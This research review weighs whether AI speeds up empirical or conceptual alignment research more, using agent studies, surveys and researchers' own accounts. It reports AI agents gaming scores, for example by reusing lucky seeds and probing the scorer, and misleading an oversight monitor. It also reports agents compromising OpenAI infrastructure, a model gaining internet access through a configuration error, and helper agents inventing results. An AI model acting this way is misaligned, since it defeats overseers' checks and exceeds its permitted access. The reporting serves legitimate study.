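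*Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, an older proposal for a shared computing service, describes the time alignment researchers lose to applying for compute grants and maintaining servers. It also warns that independent researchers may have no access to chips with large memories. This account is plausible but doesn't measure the problem, and prices and grant programmes have probably changed since.

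Estimates of elasticity don't include delays of this kind. A firm with its own data centre can move chips between projects, but an independent researcher who needs a grant may wait two months to run a two-day experiment. A language model that drafts the application in an hour saves very little of that time. For this researcher, experiments are slow even though they need little compute, and the ten-week calculation applies with waiting time in place of running time.

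### Choosing experiments well

If chips are scarce, a group's choice of experiments matters more. Whitfill and Wu give this as a reason why labour and compute might be substitutes, because researchers with more time can generate better ideas, design their experiments more carefully, and use small experiments to decide which large ones are worth running.

Suppose only a quarter of the ten-week projects produce an informative result, so that a group needs 40 weeks on average to get one. Tripling the speed of reading and thinking, which take up the first two weeks, reduces this to just under 35 weeks. If better criticism raised the share of informative projects to a half, the group would need only 20 weeks, even if it read no faster. Raising the share from 25% to 29% would save about as much time as tripling the speed of reading and thinking.

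The best answer to the objection that conceptual help is wasted when experiments limit the pace of research is that it can help researchers choose better experiments. But the possible gain depends on how many experiments are currently uninformative. A group whose projects already succeed 80% of the time could become at most 1.25 times as fast by choosing better.

Getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones could help just as much. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version includes a parameter for how well researchers can do this. If the parameter stays constant, it doesn't affect their conclusions. If language models steadily improved researchers' predictions, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments, and an elasticity near zero would be less of an obstacle.

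People find it hard to choose experiments well. In the Stanford studies, expert ratings barely predicted which ideas would work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on AI research decisions. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans about half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. These are a company's figures for its own models, and a better decision doesn't always save an experiment. Still, they suggest that models are becoming useful for deciding which experiments to run, which matters more when compute is scarce.

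Choosing an experiment is conceptual work, but much of the time it saves would have been spent running experiments. As models get better at choosing experiments, compute limits experiments less, which makes it harder for the minority to argue that empirical work gains less from AI than conceptual work does.

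## Debugging and infrastructure as limits on experiments

The minority's fifth premise is that debugging and infrastructure (the servers, software and data handling behind an experiment) keep empirical work slow even for a team with enough chips. Three of the four attempts at autonomous research in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* failed during implementation or evaluation, which was a good reason to believe the premise. Several later results make the premise much harder to defend, at least for experiments that finish quickly and produce a clear score.

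### How small mistakes ruin long experiments

An experiment has many steps, and most depend on earlier ones. Suppose the insecure-code team gives an agent a 100-step job in which any mistake ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, the job succeeds with probability *p*^100.

| Steps done correctly | Success on a 20-step job | Success on a 100-step job |
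|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right still fails almost two thirds of 100-step jobs. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would be hard to notice on any one step, but the agent would then complete nine in ten of these jobs. Agents can therefore become useful for long experiments quite suddenly.

The calculation underestimates how often agents succeed when they can fix their own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine tenths of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a mistake behind, and it again completes about 90% of the jobs.

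But an agent can only repair a mistake it notices. A crash is easy to notice. Suppose, though, that the team's script loads the control data for both halves of the comparison. The training finishes and the grader produces plausible numbers. Nothing in the output looks like an error, so the team concludes that insecure code has no special effect.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to fix safety failures, and compares it with a simpler method that uses fixed settings. When the researchers used the settings chosen for one small model on another of similar size, the second model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 46% to 12%. Someone who measured only safety could have missed this damage. The agent avoided this drop by making 85% of the training data ordinary examples, but that left little room for safety data, and the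 fix was much weaker than on the original model.

Slow feedback makes these problems worse. A team that runs one experiment at a time can try about 17 versions a year if each run takes three weeks, but 48 a day if each takes half an hour. A mistake in a half-hour run also wastes very little time.

### Nine agents and a single score

The first of two Anthropic studies on this question appeared in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

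PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat responses. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents proposed their own methods, wrote the code, ran the training and shared their findings on a forum. This work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

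The comparison is uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let the agents use the test data to choose between methods, so some of the 0.97 probably reflects a close fit to that particular test. Still, agents that couldn't debug seem unlikely to have produced a gap this large.

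The agents' way of working is at least as relevant to the fifth premise as their score. They did worse when Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. Without it, they ran tests that needed little compute before committing to full training. Wen and colleagues also describe an advantage over automated search methods that use only the final score. If training becomes unstable, such a method may drop the idea, whereas an agent can find the cause in the training log, change the settings and try again. These observations come from development runs, which the researchers didn't validate at full scale.

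The development runs are also evidence against the minority's view of where models are most useful. In some runs, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and the agents then made much less progress. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work. This resembles the ideation–execution gap and suggests that the agents succeeded because they could test ideas quickly rather than because they started with especially good ones.

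The methods transferred to other settings with mixed results. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved performance by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its earlier score as 0.78, so nobody seems to have tested the 0.97 method at that scale.

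The agents also tried to game the score. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and stopped using the teacher. Others repeated the training with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or used the scoring system to work out some of the correct answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

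People did more in the study than propose research directions, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, regards as the only meaningful human role. They also chose the problem, built the datasets, removed shortcuts from them and caught the cheating. Without that work, a score of 0.97 would mean very little. The directions did help, because when every agent started without one, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

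### Ten failures with benchmarks

The April agents worked on one unusually tidy problem. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Other agents had first surveyed the literature for them.

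In each round, an agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. An automated monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a more capable model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the original model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve every benchmark. With two benchmarks, closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that left either benchmark unimproved would score zero.

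The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Unlike the April method tried on Sonnet 4, they still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, though these larger models were small by commercial standards.

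All ten reported methods also made the model worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A method failed the check on general ability only if its results were clearly worse than the original model's, and the samples were so small that a drop of about 11 points could pass. Chen and colleagues therefore say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged.

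For the human baseline, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each human had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 that had been tested.

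The comparison between agents and researchers also depends heavily on whether it uses average or best results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method, found in more than 150 attempts, did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which was one researcher's single attempt.

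Chen and colleagues found that the agents got similar results in 30 runs that each began from a researcher's proposal and 30 that didn't. This makes the human role that Clark singled out look less important, at least where good benchmarks and a large literature already exist. The agents drew heavily on that literature. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods used a single published technique.

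The monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. Some had built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or had misled the monitor about what they were doing. None of the reported winners came from a cheating attempt. The true rate could be higher, since another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 did the final checking. Chen and colleagues also warn that a future agent might try harder to avoid detection.

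In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is much closer to real alignment work than fixing a small open model, but the trial measured success with the same kind of automated audit that the agent was trying to improve on, and it covered only the ten failures.

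The study's most important limitation for the fifth premise is that its experiments were short. With 30-minute training runs, the agents could try well over a hundred methods for most failures. Chen and colleagues point out that more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. If each test took two days, five agents running one test each would finish only five tests in the time the study allowed, so they would have far fewer chances to use the same debugging skill.

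### Two questions without a score

Both Anthropic studies gave agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

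One question was whether researchers can measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its internal parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for chips.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments, wrote complete papers and fixed nearly every technical problem they met. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and repaired it. People had to fix one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools, but the agents needed no other technical help of this kind. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Before the test, nine of the eleven who answered a question about it had expected the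 agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents also caught some mistakes that hadn't caused a crash. In the project on tables, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The researchers found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported results, and the agent in charge had noticed each one. In terms of the earlier calculation, these agents were repairing many of their own mistakes.

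The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the paper on personality traits a 2 and the one on tables a 1, both clear rejections. The agent studying personality traits had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, using small tests. It then argued that no detector based on the model's internal workings could do better than existing ones. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

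Neither agent was short of money or, at first, of time. Both used less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its work complete hours before the original deadline, although its own automated reviewer had just rejected the paper. The reviewer never accepted a draft, and it identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than going back to look for a better approach.

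The human reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. One agent also found that fine-tuning a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it broadly misaligned. This result is minor, but it is relevant to the insecure-code team, and the reviewers considered it potentially interesting.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the design and interpretation of the test. To check whether the tools caused the problems, they repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found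 better data but made most of the same mistakes, and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

### Why the order comes out backwards

The minority view predicts that a model will contribute useful ideas about a research question but struggle to carry out the experiments. In the shadow evaluations, the agents ran the experiments but had trouble deciding what would answer the question. They had working code and time left over, whereas they would have run out of time with half-finished code if debugging had been the main obstacle.

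The contrast with Anthropic's August study makes this more convincing, because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. The model found effective treatments for ten alignment failures in the August study but made no substantial progress on two open-ended questions in this one. The studies differed in several ways, including the software around the model and the number of agents, but the most obvious difference is that the August agents received a score after every attempt, so they knew when to abandon an approach. Without a score, an agent has to judge whether a negative result means that the idea is wrong or that the test was too weak. This is roughly what the majority would expect.

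The agents did fairly well at reading the literature, proposing hypotheses and criticising drafts, which are the tasks in the minority's first three premises, so it would be too simple to conclude that models are good at empirical work and bad at conceptual work. They failed at judging how much evidence they needed and at rethinking a project that was going badly. A defender of the minority view could say that experiments therefore remain slow. If so, they remain slow because agents lack judgement, and people doing purely conceptual work need judgement at least as much.

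The minority could also still be right even though the fifth premise fails, because experiments can still be slow to run. In the invented twelve-week project, empirical work would become only 1.8 times faster even if coding took no time, compared with 2 times for literature and conceptual work. If the team had enough chips to finish its runs in a day, with or without AI, eliminating coding time would make empirical work almost three times faster. Without the fifth premise, the minority's case depends much more on the fourth.

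### How much supervision agents still need

Evidence from everyday research at a large company supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on the company's own measurements.

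OpenAI's staff report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams held sessions where colleagues could get help with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell. Some of this is anecdotal, but the drop in attendance is fairly direct evidence that debugging has become less of an obstacle.

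Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. That figure excludes tasks that failed or had unclear outcomes, and it doesn't measure how long the interventions took. An agent saves a researcher most of the time on a six-hour task if she spends only 20 minutes correcting it, but only half if she has to watch it for three hours to know when to step in.

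An agent can be useful for long tasks and still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised. METR measures the length of task an agent can handle as a time horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours completes half of the tasks that take a skilled human ten hours. METR also uses an 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

An agent's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its 80% horizon is then log(0.8)/log(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. If its 50% horizon were ten hours, it could do tasks of about 3.2 hours at 80% reliability and about nine minutes at 99%. Real agents may not follow this pattern, but it shows why a long 50% horizon doesn't mean that researchers can stop checking an agent's work.

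How much this unreliability matters depends on how much work it takes to find out that a task has failed. The August agents could fail most of the time and still be useful, because a program scored every attempt and nobody had to read the bad ones. The insecure-code team could use agents in the same way to tune its fine-tuning scripts, but not to decide whether its measure of misalignment makes sense, because a person would have to think through each answer.

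### Safety pauses

In the second half of 2026, agents also faced restrictions that had little to do with whether they could get experiments to work. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, later restoring it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release.

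Further restrictions on Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, followed in August. In the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Researchers had largely moved to other experiments instead of stopping. Switching models helps a team that can study its question on any model, but not one studying a behaviour found only in the most capable model.

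In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and their use with tools after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted both training and internal use on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access before resuming training.

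When Chen and colleagues removed internet access from their agents in a test on sycophancy, they couldn't detect any loss in performance. Removing the prepared literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be partly chance. Still, the results suggest that a laboratory could keep its agents offline and give them the papers they need in advance.

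These pauses slightly support the minority view, because an agent needs access to servers to run an experiment, while a model can criticise an argument without any tools. Eleven days is short, though, and most alignment researchers outside OpenAI don't use its unreleased models. Restrictions could last longer as agents improve. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. An agent that is good at getting round a broken server may also be good at getting round a security barrier, so progress in debugging could lead laboratories to restrict what their agents can do.

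## What researchers use models for and where they report gains

If models speed up reading and arguing more than they speed up experiments, researchers who do both should notice the difference in their own work. Several surveys cover what researchers use AI for, and the answers depend heavily on who was asked. Hardly any cover how much AI helps with each activity, which is needed to compare the speedups.

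### Code first or reading first

Coding was the most common research use of AI in an early 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, reported in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of those surveyed, 81% had used generative AI in their research, and 20% used a coding agent, such as Claude Code, more than once a week. Among AI users, 97% of those coding-agent users and 77% of the rest had AI generate code. Editing prose was the next most common use, followed by getting advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only a third of AI users had ever used it to draft prose.

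These are all percentages of AI users. If everyone with a coding agent also counts as an AI user, about 82% of AI users generate code, or 66% of everyone surveyed. The third of AI users who draft prose are about 27% of everyone surveyed.

Coding is overrepresented in the sample, since nearly everyone who analyses data for a living has code to write. Anthropic also recruited them for a study that offered a subscription to Claude, which would have appealed most to people already curious about coding agents. The offer may not have mattered much, because an earlier group given a more generic invitation was fairly similar. The choice of fields probably mattered more. Even within this sample, 39% of economists used coding agents but only 4% of education researchers did. Code would presumably rank much lower in a survey of philosophers.

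*Researcher of the Future* (2025), a report by the publisher Elsevier on more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries, found that the most common uses of AI were finding and summarising new research (61%) and reviewing the literature (51%). Fewer researchers used it to draft grant proposals (41%), draft papers (38%) or analyse data (38%).

The 61% who used AI to find and summarise studies are probably a share of AI users, although *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026) presents them as a share of researchers. The figure can hardly be a share of everyone surveyed, because only 58% had used AI for work at all. If the base is that 58%, about 35% of all the researchers surveyed used AI to find and summarise studies. If the base is the 84% who had used AI for any purpose, about 51% did.

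The Elsevier survey took place in August and September 2025, a few months before interest in coding agents grew sharply. The uses Elsevier highlights also don't include writing code, so a researcher who had a model write simulation software might not be counted under any of them.

A survey of software engineering researchers offers the minority better support. In *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 of these researchers in mid-2025, of whom 339 used generative AI for research. Respondents ticked boxes for each stage of a project, and reported use was highest in writing and dissemination, followed by setting goals and designing studies. It was lower in collecting, processing and analysing data.

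However, the same researchers gave a different impression when they described their uses in their own words. Trinkenreich and colleagues sorted 243 uses described by 136 of the researchers. Writing was still the most common, with 94, but data analysis, which included writing evaluation scripts, came second with 59. Generating ideas, which included literature searches, had 52, and research design had only 9. In the checkbox answers, formal theory had the lowest use of any research method that doesn't collect data. This counts somewhat against the minority's view, although the low figure may partly reflect how few software engineering researchers do formal theory.

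These people may also use models less for code because they already program well. Demski's remark about beginners and experts suggests that answers like theirs partly depend on people's own skills.

Smaller surveys mostly find that researchers use models more for language tasks than for coding. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) counted 34 mentions of language tasks and 22 of coding at a workshop on research software. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) found that 79 of 83 thesis students used AI, most often to understand and organise earlier literature.

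| Who answered | Percentages are of | Literature | Writing | Code or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scientists (Anthropic) | AI users | no figure given | about 33% draft prose | about 82% generate code |
| Researchers worldwide (*Researcher of the Future*) | probably AI users | 61% find and summarise studies | 38% draft papers | 38% analyse data |
| Thesis students (*Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing*) | AI users | 88.6% organise earlier work | 78.5% draft or rewrite text | 60.8% analyse data |

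Some of the disagreement in the table comes from the wording. Anthropic counted editing separately from drafting, while the students' survey combined drafting with rewriting. Asking a model to fix the grammar of one paragraph would therefore count toward the students' 78.5% but not the social scientists' 33%.

### Frequent use and large gains

These percentages count how many people use a model for a task, not how much they gain from it. A task can be popular with AI users even if the model saves each of them very little time.

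Suppose that in one week a researcher uses a model to polish ten paragraphs, saving five minutes each, and also uses it for five literature searches, saving 15 minutes each, and two analysis scripts, saving three hours each. Editing is her most frequent use but saves only 50 minutes, compared with 75 minutes for the searches and six hours for the scripts. In a survey of which tasks she uses AI for, all three would count equally. Her answers would be the same even if the scripts contained a mistake that took a day to find.

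How often researchers use models for a task also depends on what their job consists of. In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues (2026) analysed June 2024 survey answers from 6,215 researchers at two large German research organisations. The adoption figures are out of date, but the researchers tended to use AI most for the tasks that took up most of their time, and that pattern may have lasted. If so, literature work may come first in a worldwide survey because every researcher reads, and code may come first among economists because they spend their days on data. Neither ranking would then show where models help most.

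Over the six months before Anthropic's survey, coding-agent users started about 10% more empirical projects and posted about 75% more working papers than other respondents in the same discipline and at the same career stage. But there was no sign that they submitted more new papers to journals.

One simple explanation for this is that coding agents were new and papers take a long time to finish. Anthropic considers a less simple explanation possible too, that agents speed up the early, code-heavy part of a project and then stop helping when the argument has to satisfy a referee. Early adopters may also have already been more productive. The figures count papers but don't assess their quality. Respondents seemed to think that the number of papers could rise without their quality rising too, since 70% were more optimistic about AI helping people write publishable papers than about its effect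 on their field.

### METR's estimates of the gain

From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using models. The respondents included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, along with software engineers, founders and managers. The median reported gains were threefold in speed and 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the question about value.

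METR asked respondents three questions about value: how many months they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves, without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months to do one month's work should also say that they would have produced about half as much, but answers to the first and third questions differed more than METR expected. People seem to find it hard to estimate what they would have done without AI, even when they try to be careful.

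METR has other reasons to doubt the figures. In an early 2025 experiment, it found that developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the new survey. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

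There is little reason to expect researchers to exaggerate their gains equally in conceptual and empirical work. If they did, a survey would still rank the tasks correctly. The 40-point error came from programming, where developers can at least see whether their code runs. A researcher who discusses ideas with a model has even less to correct her impression. On the other hand, a programmer may be impressed by a large amount of unnecessary code. I don't know which way to adjust the comparison, and we can't work it out from METR's survey.

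METR asked respondents how they divided their working time between activities and how much they used AI for each. It has not published a breakdown of gains by activity, and says it lacked the capacity to analyse all the data. A rough test of the minority's claim would be whether people who mostly read and write report larger gains than people who mostly code. The two groups would differ in many other ways, but the comparison would still be more relevant to the claim than any of the percentages above.

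### Theorists who find little help

Individual accounts can at least compare different tasks done by the same person. Demski reported in 2024 that models helped him more with coding than with mathematical philosophy, but he was using models that are now very old.

Some alignment theorists still had much the same experience in 2026. Two who work together on agent foundations, which tries to formalise ideas such as agency and optimisation, use a model almost every day. They find it most useful as an improved search engine for finding known facts relevant to their problem. Occasionally it can combine several such facts into a technically dense proof. They have found it almost always useless for new ideas, because its suggestions use words that sound relevant but don't make sense together.

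Their experience with code changed much more. Until early 2026, models had contributed little to the kind of programming they do, but coding agents then sped it up dramatically. They still consider the agents' taste mediocre and wouldn't let one run their research code unsupervised. When they tried newer models later in the year, they saw improvements on tasks where earlier models were already fairly good, but hadn't yet judged how well the newer ones handle new theory.

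These are only two researchers, but they do the kind of work the minority's claim is about. Their account supports the premise about literature but contradicts the one about drafting arguments. They also report the largest recent gain in coding, as the majority would expect.

The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) holds a milder version of the same view. In August he described coding as the most straightforward use of language models, for instance to compute an example too messy to do by hand. He thinks that in 2026 some interactions with models began to improve his understanding of mathematics overall, but that the effect is still relatively small.

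### Theorists who find a lot of help

Other mathematicians are much more positive. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that early adopters were surprised that models could help them make new discoveries as well as solve puzzles. The best collection of first-hand accounts is *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs conducted in September and early October. It includes about half of the written answers, chosen at random, which makes it less selective than a search for striking testimony.

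One respondent wrote that proving a lemma, a minor result needed for a larger proof, used to take a few days and could now take an hour. The same respondent wrote that rewriting material to fit a more general version of an idea had become orders of magnitude faster. Another wrote that they could now pursue several projects at once, and that they spent less time on small details and more on formulating problems and seeing how the pieces fit together. A third wrote that they had solved several research questions with AI and were excited to understand the answers.

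Some respondents also credit models with ideas. One called AI at least as helpful as an advisor, and found it hard to say whether an idea had come from the model or from the discussion with it. Another said they rarely got stuck any more because there was always another suggestion to try. These accounts are close to what the minority has in mind, and they resemble Carlsmith's remark that models are helpful as thought partners, which is one of the few favourable reports from someone who does conceptual work outside mathematics.

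The respondent with the endless suggestions had also missed some obvious observations because the model hadn't made them: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th." Another tested a model on a small lemma and got a faulty proof. The model also claimed that the result was well known but couldn't produce citations for it. A third found that checking a model's answers often took longer than working them out from books and colleagues.

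The largest speedup reported in these survey answers is in coding. A respondent whose research involves a lot of programming wrote that AI had made writing code dozens or hundreds of times more efficient, but that it also produced excessive code that was impossible to review. The estimate is probably exaggerated, and it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Still, this testimony for coding is stronger than the survey's best testimony for theoretical work.

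Mathematics is also an imperfect stand-in for conceptual work, because a proof can be checked. Many of the gains are in the parts that are easiest to check, such as proving lemmas, finding known results and spotting errors. One respondent spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong. After AI found a much shorter correct one, the respondent decided to leave technical proofs to AI and concentrate on the "more conceptual part". If this is common, models speed up the checkable part of theory and leave the rest to people. Theorists could then accurately report large gains even if models did nothing for the part that corresponds to conceptual alignment research.

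*What comes with cheap math?* describes research done mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several times, there were large gaps between the model's claims in English and its proofs in Lean. Even with formal checking, the researcher could not confidently say that the work was faster than it would have been without AI, because using AI directed attention to different things.

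### First-hand reports on experiments

Testimony about experiments is just as divided. Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who used to explore a new idea by putting together something rough himself or asking a student to run a short test. Now he gives the question to Claude Code and, after a few days of GPU time, gets a first answer with almost no human effort. This is a large gain for empirical work, at the stage where he decides whether an idea deserves more attention. But the experiment still takes a few days of computing, as the fourth premise would predict.

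The alignment team at Arcadia Impact had less success. It built a scaffold, meaning software that organises how models carry out a task, partly to speed up its own research. In *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026), the team reports that the scaffold was not valuable for this purpose, although it was useful for finding ways in which automated alignment research fails. This is only one tool, and the team might still have gained a lot from an ordinary coding agent. But it suggests that Anthropic's results with its own agents don't necessarily carry over to a small group with less time to build benchmarks and checks for its agents.

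The first-hand reports lean towards the majority. The alignment theorists, Pixton and the mathematician who programs all describe coding as the clearest gain, and theorists who praise models often praise them for results they can check. But these people chose to write about AI, used different models and mean different things by "useful". Somebody who compares a model with having no help will report a larger gain than somebody who compares it with a good colleague.

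### A trial by research stage

Even with better questions, surveys can also miss the time a model saves by making experiments unnecessary. If a model's objection leads the insecure-code team to drop half of its planned runs, the team may well remember the experiments as quick and give the model no credit.

A randomised trial could avoid the problem by varying the research stages at which teams can use AI. One group of teams would use models only for reading, framing and arguing, a second only for designing, coding and analysing experiments, a third throughout, and a fourth not at all. The researchers would then compare how long whole projects took to find out at which stages AI saved time.

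The invented twelve-week project shows what such a trial could detect. The middle column of the table below uses the original figures, in which AI halves the time spent reading and arguing and makes coding four times faster. The last column also assumes that better criticism halves the four weeks of running and analysing.

| AI allowed for | Weeks, original figures | Weeks, if criticism also improves the experiments |
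|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 |
| Literature and conceptual work | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Empirical work | 9 | 9 |
| Everything | 7.5 | 5.5 |

With the original figures, AI for empirical work saves more time. If criticism also improves the experiments, AI for literature and conceptual work saves slightly more. In both cases, teams surveyed about the time they saved on reading and arguing would report a week and a half.

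The trial would also have to measure quality, since a team can finish early by reaching a bad conclusion. Experts who didn't know which teams had used AI could assess the results, ideally after follow-up work had exposed some of the mistakes. For purely conceptual projects, there might be no such follow-up, and the experts would have to rely on their own reasoning to judge the arguments.

This trial is unlikely to be run soon, probably mainly because of its cost. Suppose the length of similar projects has a standard deviation of four weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.5-week difference between the two middle rows of the original figures, at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 112 projects in each of those groups. To detect the half-week difference in the last column, it would need about 1,000 in each. Having each team do several small projects would reduce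 these numbers, but a good objection would prevent less wasted work in a short project.

Anthropic is running a randomised experiment that gives social scientists access to Claude Code. It should provide much better evidence than the survey on whether coding agents increase output. To show which stage of research benefits, though, it would have to restrict what participants use the agents for, and that could be hard to enforce. A researcher given a model for debugging can easily ask it what to test, and people in the group without AI may use it anyway. METR expects trials of this kind to become more expensive as models improve, because tasks will take so much longer without AI than with it.

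## Whether fluent argument amounts to conceptual progress

Measuring how long a conceptual project takes is easier than judging whether it achieved anything. A model can write twenty pages on the insecure-code result in a few minutes, and the pages may read well, but conceptual progress requires a lasting gain in understanding that changes what informed people conclude or do.

### Tests that can disagree

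That definition suggests four things to look for in a piece of conceptual work:

- It removes a confusion, for instance because people stop using one word for two different things.
- It survives criticism from people who know the subject.
- It changes a decision or the design of a study.
- Other researchers take it up in their own work.

To see how these tests behave, imagine that a model gives the insecure-code team four pieces of text.

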